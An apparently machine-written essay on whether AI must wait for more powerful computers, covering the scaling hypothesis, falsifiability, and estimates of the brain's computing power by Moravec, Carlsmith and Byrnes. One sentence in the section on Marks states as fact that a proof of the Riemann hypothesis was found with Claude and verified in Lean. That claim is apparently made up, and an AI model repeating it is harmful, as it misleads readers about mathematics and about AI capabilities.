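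The idea behind the motto is the *scaling hypothesis*, that a model's abilities grow with the compute used to train it. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The weak version concerns *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it was not trained on. Researchers have found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the task, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%. If a developer used ten times the compute and the loss did not fall, that would be evidence against the weak version.

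The strong version of the hypothesis is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this is unfalsifiable, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks some ability, a still larger one may have it. This is a fair complaint about how people state the hypothesis, but supporters can answer it by naming an ability and a model size in advance, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend.

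Evidence for the weak version doesn't settle the strong one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates whether scaling will keep producing gains from whether those gains will ever amount to general intelligence. Loss could keep falling as predicted for another decade, and people could still disagree about whether scaling will lead to general intelligence.

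Someone who has stated a threshold can raise it. In 1976 Moravec estimated that an intelligent nervous system was a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. In 1998 he assumed that AI would need 100 million MIPS, about a hundred million times the PDP-10's speed. If computers double in speed every two years, the extra factor of 100 adds about 13 years to the wait. Such a revision is reasonable if it comes from new evidence, such as a new measurement of the nervous system, but suspicious if the only reason for it is that AI didn't arrive on time.

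People can also move a deadline, or set one too vague to miss. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to the paper, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Nothing that happens after 2026 could contradict that prediction. The paper treats the whole collection as a case of shifting timelines, which is less convincing because many of the dates come from different people. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and other people's different dates don't show that he changed his prediction.

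If a very fast computer has failed, a defender of the claim can also reply that perhaps AI needs many processors working at once. Marks (2018), in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, quotes the neuroscientist Liqun Luo on how the brain follows a tennis ball. Many cells in the retina respond together, and parallel circuits extract the ball's direction and speed within two or three connections. Marks objects that, by the Church–Turing thesis, anything a fast modern computer does could in principle have been done on the simple machine that Turing described in the 1930s. The objection works against a demand for an ordinary parallel computer. Such a demand is only a demand for more speed, because a single processor with enough memory can take the steps of a million processors in turn.

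Marks goes further and concludes that faster computers "are not going to start creating new ideas". He compares asking for them to a man who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, sells them at one, and hears from his accountant that he needs a bigger truck. But the Church–Turing thesis can't establish his conclusion, because it concerns what a machine could do with unlimited time, and people who ask for faster computers are complaining about time. The comparison works only if the program would fail at any speed, as the business loses money on every pound, and that was the point in dispute. His conclusion also looks wrong now that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed Lean's mechanical check.

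A defender can also blame budgets, as Moravec and Brooks did for the years before 1990. This explanation may well be true, but it changes the claim from one about the computers that exist to one about the computers that AI researchers can use. There was nearly always a more powerful computer somewhere, so unless someone specifies beforehand whose computer counts, a defender can explain almost any failure this way.

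### The claim that only the program is missing

McCarthy's view was just as hard to refute, because "There exists a program that would make this computer intelligent" is also an existential statement. A computer with a finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, but that number can be enormous. The Manchester computer of 1950, with storage for about 165,000 binary digits, could hold 2^165,000 different patterns, a number nearly 50,000 digits long. Researchers don't pick programs at random, but they have tried almost none of these patterns.

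Watkins gives "there exists a solution to this problem" as an example of this kind of statement, and describes a man looking for a cure for a disease. If the man gives up after three years of hard work, he has in effect tested and refuted the hypothesis that three years of hard work would produce a cure. If he never gives up, whatever happens, his belief in a cure has become an article of faith. McCarthy's claim had no time limit, so the decades that passed without the program didn't contradict it, any more than they contradicted Moravec's.

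People who believe that AI lacks the right program can also explain failure without giving up their view. They can say that AI needs more new ideas than anyone expected, or a different kind of idea (perhaps about learning, when people had been working on logic), or that researchers worked on the wrong problems.

A shortage of hardware and a missing idea don't exhaust the possibilities. In 2001 Brooks weighed up each of his four explanations for the shortcomings of computer models of living things:

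- Researchers might have a few settings wrong. Neural networks might work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three, or simulated evolution with a population of 100,000 instead of a thousand. Brooks thought this unlikely, because somebody would have stumbled on the right combination by then.
- The models might be too simple, although researchers already had all the parts. He doubted that this could be true of so many different areas of biology at once.
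- Computers might be too slow. Here he had a recent example. Kasparov was surprised by Deep Blue's "ability to play as though it had a plan", but the program did no strategic planning. It was essentially the program he had been playing since the late 1980s, with a deeper and faster search.
- The models might lack something that nobody had yet imagined. Brooks compared this to a simulation of falling objects whose programmers had left out mass. The objects would fall correctly, and the mistake would show only when they collided.

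A disappointing model looks much the same whichever of the four explanations is correct. Brooks's reason for dismissing wrong settings also depends on how thoroughly people had searched. Trying a setting takes computing time, and a larger population or a deeper network takes more. By Brooks's account, scientists' computers had hardly improved between about 1975 and the early 1990s, so scientists may never have properly tested the settings that needed the most computing time.

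Neural networks later improved with more layers, more data and faster chips. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin write that the basic methods already existed in the 1980s, while Humphrys credits theoretical breakthroughs with making bigger networks possible. Several of Brooks's explanations may have been true at once. The explanation that something unimagined is missing is still the hardest to rule out, because nobody can list the places to look for it.

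### What would count against each version

The claims differ in what evidence could count against them.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence that does not refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: no program could do the task on this computer | One program that does the task on this computer or a weaker one | Success on a much larger computer |
| Sufficiency, with no threshold stated | None | Failure on any computer |
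| Sufficiency, with a stated threshold | Computers above the threshold, plenty of time to use them, and no result | Failure below the threshold |
| Only the program is missing | A proof that every possible program needs more than the computer can supply | Any number of failed programs |
| Shortest route: faster computers are the quickest way | Researchers with slow computers get there first | An efficient program that somebody writes afterwards |

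The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. This is why people have tried running modern chess programs on old machines. But running a finished model on a 30-year-old computer can refute only a claim about the compute needed to run it, not the compute needed to train it.

Success on a large computer does not prove that the task needed one. Deep Blue was fast enough to win, and an experimenter could slow it down until it lost. That would show how much speed Deep Blue's program needs, but another program might need far less.

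The sufficiency claim is harder to refute than it looks, even when it states a threshold. Suppose someone says that 10²⁶ operations are enough for a certain ability, and a company uses that many without getting it. The company may have used a poor method or bad data, so one failure is only weak evidence against the claim. Failures by several well-funded teams with different methods would be hard to explain away.

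The ideal test of the shortest-route claim would compare a history in which researchers got faster computers with one in which they didn't. Only one of these histories happens, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether groups with faster machines found better methods sooner.

### Running the program slowly

Someone who says that a program works and needs only a faster computer can run it on a slow one and wait for the result. McCarthy made this point when he challenged Moravec to demonstrate vision over a weekend. The computer must have enough memory, or at least enough tape or disk, and the task must not require a response in real time. A slow program can't keep up with a falling ball, but an experimenter can give it a recording of the ball instead.

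The practical limit is patience. A million seconds is 11.6 days.

| Shortfall in speed | One second of work | A five-minute conversation | 1,000 trials of one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 17 minutes | 3.5 days | 11.6 days |
| A millionfold | 11.6 days | 9.5 years | 32 years |
| A billionfold | 32 years | 9,500 years | 32,000 years |

If computers were a million times too slow, a programmer could still show one recognising a picture in under a fortnight, provided a fast enough machine would do it in a second. But Turing's imitation game would take too long for anyone to play. Debugging would also be hopeless, because a programmer who had to see each result before making the next change would get only about 31 attempts a year. A program that had to learn from a child's twenty years of experience would take twenty million years.

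So the test suits people who say they already have the program. If they can't produce even a slow demonstration of something small, they probably don't have it. The test doesn't address Moravec's other argument, that a fast computer helps people *find* the program.

### How much a failure should lower confidence

A failure can count against a claim without refuting it. To see how much, suppose a person gives an 80% chance that some ability AI still lacks has a compute threshold between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations, and a 20% chance that hardware alone will never be enough. The person spreads the 80% evenly over the 20 factors of ten in that range, so each gets 4%.

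This is the same problem as looking for a letter in a desk. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine an 80% chance that a letter was in one of eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it was somewhere else. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary locked drawers for "somewhere else". This makes ten equally likely drawers, so after *n* empty ones the chance that the letter is in one of the remaining real drawers is (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*).

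For the compute threshold there are 20 drawers that open and five locked ones. After *n* factors of ten without success,

chance that there is a threshold in the range = (20 − *n*)/(25 − *n*)

chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds = 1/(25 − *n*).

After six failures, 19 drawers are left, and 14 of them open. The 80% has fallen to 14/19, or about 74%, but the chance of success at the next step has risen from 4% to 5.3%.

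| Factors of ten without success | Years, if compute doubles every two years | Chance of a threshold in the range | Chance that the next tenfold succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 6 | 40 | 74% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 66 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 19 | 126 | 17% | 17% |

Multiplying 10²⁰ by ten six times gives 10²⁶, a size that the largest training runs have probably already passed. A person who started out 80% confident in the claim could see every attempt in that range fail and, without being irrational, still put the odds in its favor at nearly three to one. They would also give the next computer a slightly better chance of success than they gave the last. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take a century of failure to bring them down to even odds.

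People find this hard to work out. Falk and colleagues tested 61 students, and none gave a correct set of numbers for either question. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next drawer rises. Many kept one of the two figures fixed, and one insisted that the chance that the letter was in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Drawing two locked drawers helped a lot. In a later group of 109, 48 got the overall chance right and 73 got the chance for the next drawer right, but none of them could then solve the same problem about waiting for a bus.

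The result depends heavily on the width of the starting range. If the 80% covered only the eight factors of ten from 10²⁰ to 10²⁸, six failures would cut that probability to 50%. If it covered forty factors of ten, they would cut it only to 77%. Widening the range makes each failure count for less, as enlarging the sea does in the mermaid example. A person who, like the student with the desk, moves the whole range upwards after each failure will stay at 80% forever.

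The calculation also assumes that once the hardware reaches the threshold, somebody finds the program before computing power grows another tenfold. Falk and colleagues mention that someone searching the desk may likewise overlook a letter that is there. Suppose instead that researchers with enough computing power have only a one in ten chance of finding the program during each tenfold increase. Six failures then lower the 80% only to 78%. There is also an 18% chance that the hardware is already sufficient and the program is missing.

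Slow discovery therefore makes the claim even harder to refute, but it conflicts with the sufficiency claim that AI would follow "with little further insight". If researchers can have a sufficient computer for decades without finding the program, they evidently needed a good deal of insight, and McCarthy was closer to the truth.

It also matters whether each attempt covers new ground. A note with the online copy of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a model from Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in which somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias every year to decide whether AI arrives. By 2012, 56 years had passed without AI since the Dartmouth workshop. The probability of so long a wait is only 0.3% if the chance of AI is 10% a year, but 57% if the chance is 1% a year. Failure in this model therefore lowers the chance for next year, whereas an empty drawer raises the chance for the next drawer.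 Trying a computer ten times larger is like opening a new drawer, while spending another year with the same computer and methods is more like tossing the coin again.

### Hard to refute and possibly true

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks complained about people who told him he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After seeing it play films, take pictures and do arithmetic, Newton would have no idea of its limits. He might not guess that it needed recharging, and he might wonder if it could turn lead into gold. Future technology far enough from our own is like magic because we don't know its limits, and Brooks wrote that an argument relying on it "can never be refuted."

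He was criticizing claims about what AGI will be able to do, not writing about hardware. But his complaint also applies to the argument that AI must wait for a more powerful computer when that argument doesn't state the computer's speed, because then nobody can say what the computer would fail to do.

The defender can reply that a claim may be hard to refute and also true. "Coelacanths exist" is an existential statement, and people who thought the fish extinct were wrong. Humphrys thinks that the "not enough stuff" arguments he collected have largely turned out to be right. Faster machines repeatedly made older algorithms useful, and anyone who had dropped the idea in 1990 because it was unfalsifiable would have missed that. Watkins was strict about what counts as empirical, but he thought that refusing to learn from disappointment was sometimes "more scientifically fruitful" than giving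 up.

I find no way around this reply as far as it goes, but it does not favour the deferral argument over its rival.

McCarthy's claim about a missing program is just as hard to refute, and the two claims can't both be true of the same task and the same computer. Being irrefutable therefore can't count in favour of either. A theory of where to look can help. Watkins reports that Popper searched the history of science for free-standing existential hypotheses and found none. The best candidate, "there exists an element with atomic number 72", turned out to be part of a wider, testable theory.

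### What a testable version must state

A testable deferral argument has to name the task, the threshold, the type of machine and the deadline, because its defenders can explain away a failure by changing any of these that were left unspecified.

A test of the claim needs a pass mark as well as a named task. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who found that an ability can seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model does sums with five-digit answers, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If only fully correct answers count, its score jumps from 3% to 59%. An experimenter who gives credit for each digit sees gradual improvement and no obvious threshold. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest that researchers register their predictions and measures before running the test, as many social scientists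 do.

Defenders of the claim should give the threshold as a number and state whether it applies to training or to running the AI. They should also state in advance whether ordinary digital chips are enough and whose machines count. The deadline should include a stated period for people to find the program after the hardware arrives, since otherwise defenders can always ask for a few more years.

Brooks gives an example from outside AI of an extrapolation precise enough to be proved wrong. The storage in an iPod costing $400 or less rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Continuing the trend to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more than $400. Anyone could see that the extrapolation was wrong by a factor of about 600.

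A deferral argument of the same kind might be: "Within three years of the first training run of 10²⁹ FLOP on digital chips, some model will design new tests of AI that METR's staff judge good enough to use. No model trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP will do so before then." If the three years pass without a usable test, the claim that 10²⁹ FLOP is sufficient is wrong. If a model trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP designs one first, the claim that at least 10²⁷ FLOP is necessary is wrong, even if larger models do well later.

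## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Anyone who wants to state a compute threshold for human-level AI has to estimate it from the brain, the only working example. The usual method is to find a part of the nervous system whose job a program can also do, measure how much computation the program needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. Moravec did this in 1976 and 1998, both times starting with vision because robots' programs already performed operations much like those of the *retina*, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

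### A PDP-10 against the eye

In 1976 Moravec took as his unit the simple filter that kept a PDP-10 busy for 160 seconds on a picture of a million points. He assumed that the eye handles ten such pictures a second. He also estimated that the visual cortex, which processes what the eye sends to the brain, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If every layer works on every picture, the visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second, and the PDP-10 fell short by a factor of

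10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec then cut the gap to 100,000, his allowance for operations that a program can skip.

The 160-second figure was based on timing a computer on a smaller picture. The figure of a thousand operations was based on tissue thickness and an assumption that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and the size of the cut was a guess at a round number.

Moravec backed this up with a second calculation, which ignored what the brain does and counted how many states it could reach. By this measure, a device that can move to any of *N* equally likely states in *t* seconds has a computing power of (log₂ *N*) ÷ *t* bits per second. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He put the PDP-10 at 10 million at most. The ratio is 4 million, or 1.5 million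 using the computer's theoretical peak, and he called it about a million.

Moravec's estimate of the gap depends heavily on how the computer is measured, and he counted the brain's parts but the computer's instructions. He also calculated the computer's speed from its parts. If the processor contained 100,000 devices that could each switch in a ten-millionth of a second, it could in principle process a trillion bits per second, and the brain's lead would shrink to a factor of 40. Moravec attributed the difference between the two measures to the computer's design, which lets people reprogram it without rewiring it. At the other extreme, he thought that someone sharing the PDP-10 with other users and running interpreted Lisp might get only 10,000 bits per second, which would put the brain 4 billion times ahead.

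The score also rewards mere unpredictability. Forty billion coins that somebody tossed a thousand times a second would do as well as Moravec's brain.

### One retina at 1,000 MIPS

The 1998 estimate dropped the coin-counting and relied on the retina alone. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, described the retina as having about 100 million neurons and a million output fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seems to process ten images a second:

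1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS.

He then took the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

His 1998 estimate is a hundred times his 1976 estimate, though the computation needed to process one point had hardly changed. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to process a million points at about one instruction per microsecond, which is 160 instructions per point. The estimate rose because he scaled up differently, not because of new measurements of the nervous system. In 1976 he multiplied by a thousand layers of visual cortex, and in 1998 he multiplied by 100,000 retinas' worth of brain.

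Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain had the power of a 3-billion-MIPS computer, an efficiency of 1/1,000 would fit just as well, so the match gives the estimate very little support.

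### Volume, neurons or connections

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only 30,000 times as large. To get his factor of 100,000, the retina must cover about a third of a square centimetre.

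Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who took part in the 1998 commentary, objected to using volume at all. The retina has to be flat to catch an image, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so a cubic millimetre of each may do very different amounts of computation. He preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina 10⁸, which makes the brain equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, or 1 million to 10 million MIPS.

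Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small", but his own numbers imply that it is 10 to 100 times too large. He may have been thinking of his other estimate, which is higher. For that estimate, he grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS.

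This method is very sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 300 million columns. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so rounding down to 100 million columns cut it by a factor of nine.

Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computation from each cubic millimetre, however many cells that took. He also distrusted counting signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". But he admitted that the retina is not typical, because it must be thin and transparent, and he could not say whether this made it do more or less computation per cubic millimetre than the rest of the brain.

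His own earlier essay supplies an awkward case for volume. In 1976 he credited elephants with brains about six times human size, and by the rule of 1998 an elephant would need 600 million MIPS. In the same essay he wrote that some birds, whose need to fly keeps them small, match the highest mammals. (He might have accepted the elephant. He thought that humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually.)

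These disagreements have a limited effect on forecasts. According to Moravec, computing power was doubling every year by 1998. At that rate, going from the lowest estimate, 1 million MIPS, to the highest, 10 billion, would take about 13 years.

### Carlsmith's review

The most thorough treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power.

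| Basis of the estimate | Whole brain, FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Modelling the signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| An image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| The brain's signal traffic compared with that of supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
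| Energy limit | about 7 × 10²¹ at most |

(Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which is close enough to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for comparisons this rough.)

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on modelling the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron affects another. He thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal's effect, which gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

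A model must also work out when each neuron fires, and the cost of that depends enormously on the detail.

| Model of a neuron | Calculation for one neuron | Whole brain, FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electric currents | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
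| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation | 10 million FLOP every millisecond | about 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10 billion FLOP every millisecond | perhaps 10²⁴ |

The bottom row requires a hundred billion times as much computing power as the top one, and neuroscientists disagree about which row is enough. Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations include more detail than is needed to reproduce the brain's abilities. Many of the experts he consulted told him that people's opinions on this come partly from gut feeling, the tradition they trained in, or a wish for their own research to matter.

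He also considered whether something other than neurons does much of the brain's computing. *Glia*, the brain's other main cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy. If modeling a glial cell took as much computing power as modeling a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the total estimate.

The retina does more than Moravec supposed. In 1998 another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might be computing too. Moravec reasonably replied that he had compared whole retinas with whole programs, so his figure covered every mechanism in the retina, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". But Carlsmith reports that the retina can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output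 better than other models use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, compared with Moravec's estimate of 10⁹. These networks may use more computation than necessary, though, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

For the visual cortex, he used a network that takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten images per second. He then had to guess what share of the cortex classifies images, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up".

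The energy limit in the table comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. But the brain may not work by operations of that kind, so this figure is not a strict ceiling on what a computer would need to match the brain.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured low figures.

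### One graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, revised Carlsmith's figures downwards. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as good and as fast at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known the method for building such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

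He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a better count than 10¹⁵, and that one FLOP per signal is enough. Those assumptions bring the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then reduces it by roughly another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would write it directly for the chip instead of simulating neurons. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take far longer to get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

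In December 2025 Byrnes added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, though 25-megahertz PCs had run good-enough imitations in the 1990s. The example shows that a faithful copy can need a hundred times as much computing power as one that is good enough. It doesn't show that the factor for brains is 100, and Byrnes says he gives that number without justification. Even without that factor, his total stays at or below 10¹⁴, and the card can do 8.3 × 10¹³.

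Memory is a more serious difficulty. Moravec assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a total of 100,000 gigabytes, and Sandberg agreed. That is far more than any gaming PC has. Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less than its synapses could hold. He estimates that a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second.

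Byrnes weakened this step in June 2024 by raising his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his 75%, saying that he had left room for error. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading it all once, even at the card's speed, would take a tenth of a second.

One commenter objected instead that the brain's connections are sparse, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers. Cards running a brain-sized model as a network of 10¹⁴ synapses would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and the commenter thought the model would need about 100 of them. Another calculated that 17 data-centre chips could supply the arithmetic for a brain with 68 trillion connections. Storing those connections would take 850 chips,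 at one byte per connection and 80 gigabytes per chip. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Byrnes answers that a good program wouldn't store the brain's connections. He may be right, but his answer depends on a method that nobody has. His main reason for doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of calculation, and make up for it with much bigger computers.

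### Enough is not the same as necessary

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses an analogy to explain what one of these figures would establish if it were correct. A town wants to build a brick bridge and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the town can't tell how few would do, because nobody has worked out the limits of bridge-building.

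An estimate of the brain's computing power can disprove the necessity claim but can't prove it. Even if Moravec had measured his factor of a million perfectly, it could not have established the claim, because a computer slower than the brain may still be fast enough. But a computer that exceeds the brain's figure and also has enough memory is fast enough, so if it doesn't think, the fault lies in the program or the training. In 2020 a chip that did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, ten such chips, at about $100,000, could already do the arithmetic.

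The brain would be better evidence of a minimum if evolution had made it nearly as efficient as possible. Moravec argued that natural selection should remove surplus neurons because they use energy, and the few circuits that biologists had mapped did look efficient. But he also argued that evolution falls short of the best design because it builds in stages, from molecules to cells to organs, and something built that way usually needs more parts than the ideal version. He presumed that physics would allow a "vastly smaller and more efficient" equal of a human being. Evolution also had to work with slow nerve signals, a problem computers don't have. Byrnes regards the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, as a workaround for this slowness.

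McCarthy held that engineers need not follow evolution's designs. He had to, because he thought a well-programmed PDP-10 could reach human-level intelligence with a millionth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. Moravec's admission about physics allows this possibility. They disagreed about whether anyone could find such an efficient design without first having a computer powerful enough to run a less efficient one.

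Moravec's comparison with aircraft engines was about that search. His examples of people trying to fly with too little power were Langley's steam-driven aircraft and the attempts at human-powered flight then under way. In August 1977, fifteen months after he wrote, Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Condor* round a figure-of-eight course. Paul MacCready had designed it with a huge, very light wing that needed hardly any power at low speed. A strong engine was therefore the quicker route to flight, by more than seventy years, but not a necessary one. It is still the only practical way to carry a planeload of passengers. If AI is like flight, far more powerful computers are the shortest route to it but are not necessary.

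The comparison with aeroplanes fails because engineers can calculate from an aeroplane's weight and wings how much power it needs to stay up, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how much computing power thinking needs. People measure brains instead.

A minimum has to come from what the task requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has guessed that a superintelligence could probably program a 286, a chip from 1982, to think as well and as fast as a person. Byrnes relays the reply that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations on every point of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage. He adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes, which he suspects is too little to hold what a person knows about the world. Such arguments set only a very low minimum. Almost any opinion about the computing power human-level AI needs fits between a 286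 and 10²¹ FLOP per second, and in early 2023 the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷.

### What it costs to find the program

All these figures are for running a mind that has already been built. Moravec expected training to need more computing power, and imagined factory supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. The difference can be far larger for modern networks. By Carlsmith's figures, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

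It takes twenty years to raise an engineer, so that training uses about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes quotes an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that about one gaming card will be enough to *train* a human-level AI from nothing, once somebody discovers how the cortex learns. He doesn't expect language models to reach human level. If a brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a card of the same speed would need about twenty years to get through a human upbringing. If a well-written program needs only 10¹², the same card could finish in three months.

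A person's first twenty years last about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. In that time, a brain would perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ per second, and 6 × 10²⁵ at the top of his preferred range. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If those estimates are right, developers have already used more computation to train a single model than a person uses in growing up, and the models still do badly at some kinds of judgment. One explanation, close to what McCarthy would have said, is that models learn less from each operation with today's methods than a child does. Someone who thinks AI needs bigger computers can answer that the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thinks. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, it would perform 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in twenty years, far more than any developer has used to train a model.

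A child also doesn't start from nothing, because evolution designed the brain that does the learning. In the 1998 discussion, Moravec estimated that this took no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", failures included, and he took the figure as a sign that engineers could manage the search. But simulating each of those lives for one year at 1 MIPS, the computing power he attributed to an insect, would take 3 × 10³¹ operations, about 300,000 times as many as a training run of 10²⁶. Engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked, and can copy some of its answers. The main uncertainty in turning a brain estimate into a date is how much computation those shortcuts save. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra made such a forecast with her "biological anchors", to which Yudkowsky objected.

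## Arguments from complexity and physics that no foreseeable computer will do

If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, engineers can already build a powerful enough computer. But some critics argue that intelligent tasks get harder so fast that a computer a million times as powerful could do only slightly more, or that chips have nearly stopped improving. Either argument would mean that AI may never arrive, however long we wait for better computers.

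### Thirty choices at every step

Suppose a program has 30 options at each step of a problem, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position. There are 900 two-step sequences, 27,000 three-step sequences and 30ⁿ sequences of *n* steps. This growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need 24 seconds to check every five-step sequence, six hours for seven steps and 19 years for ten.

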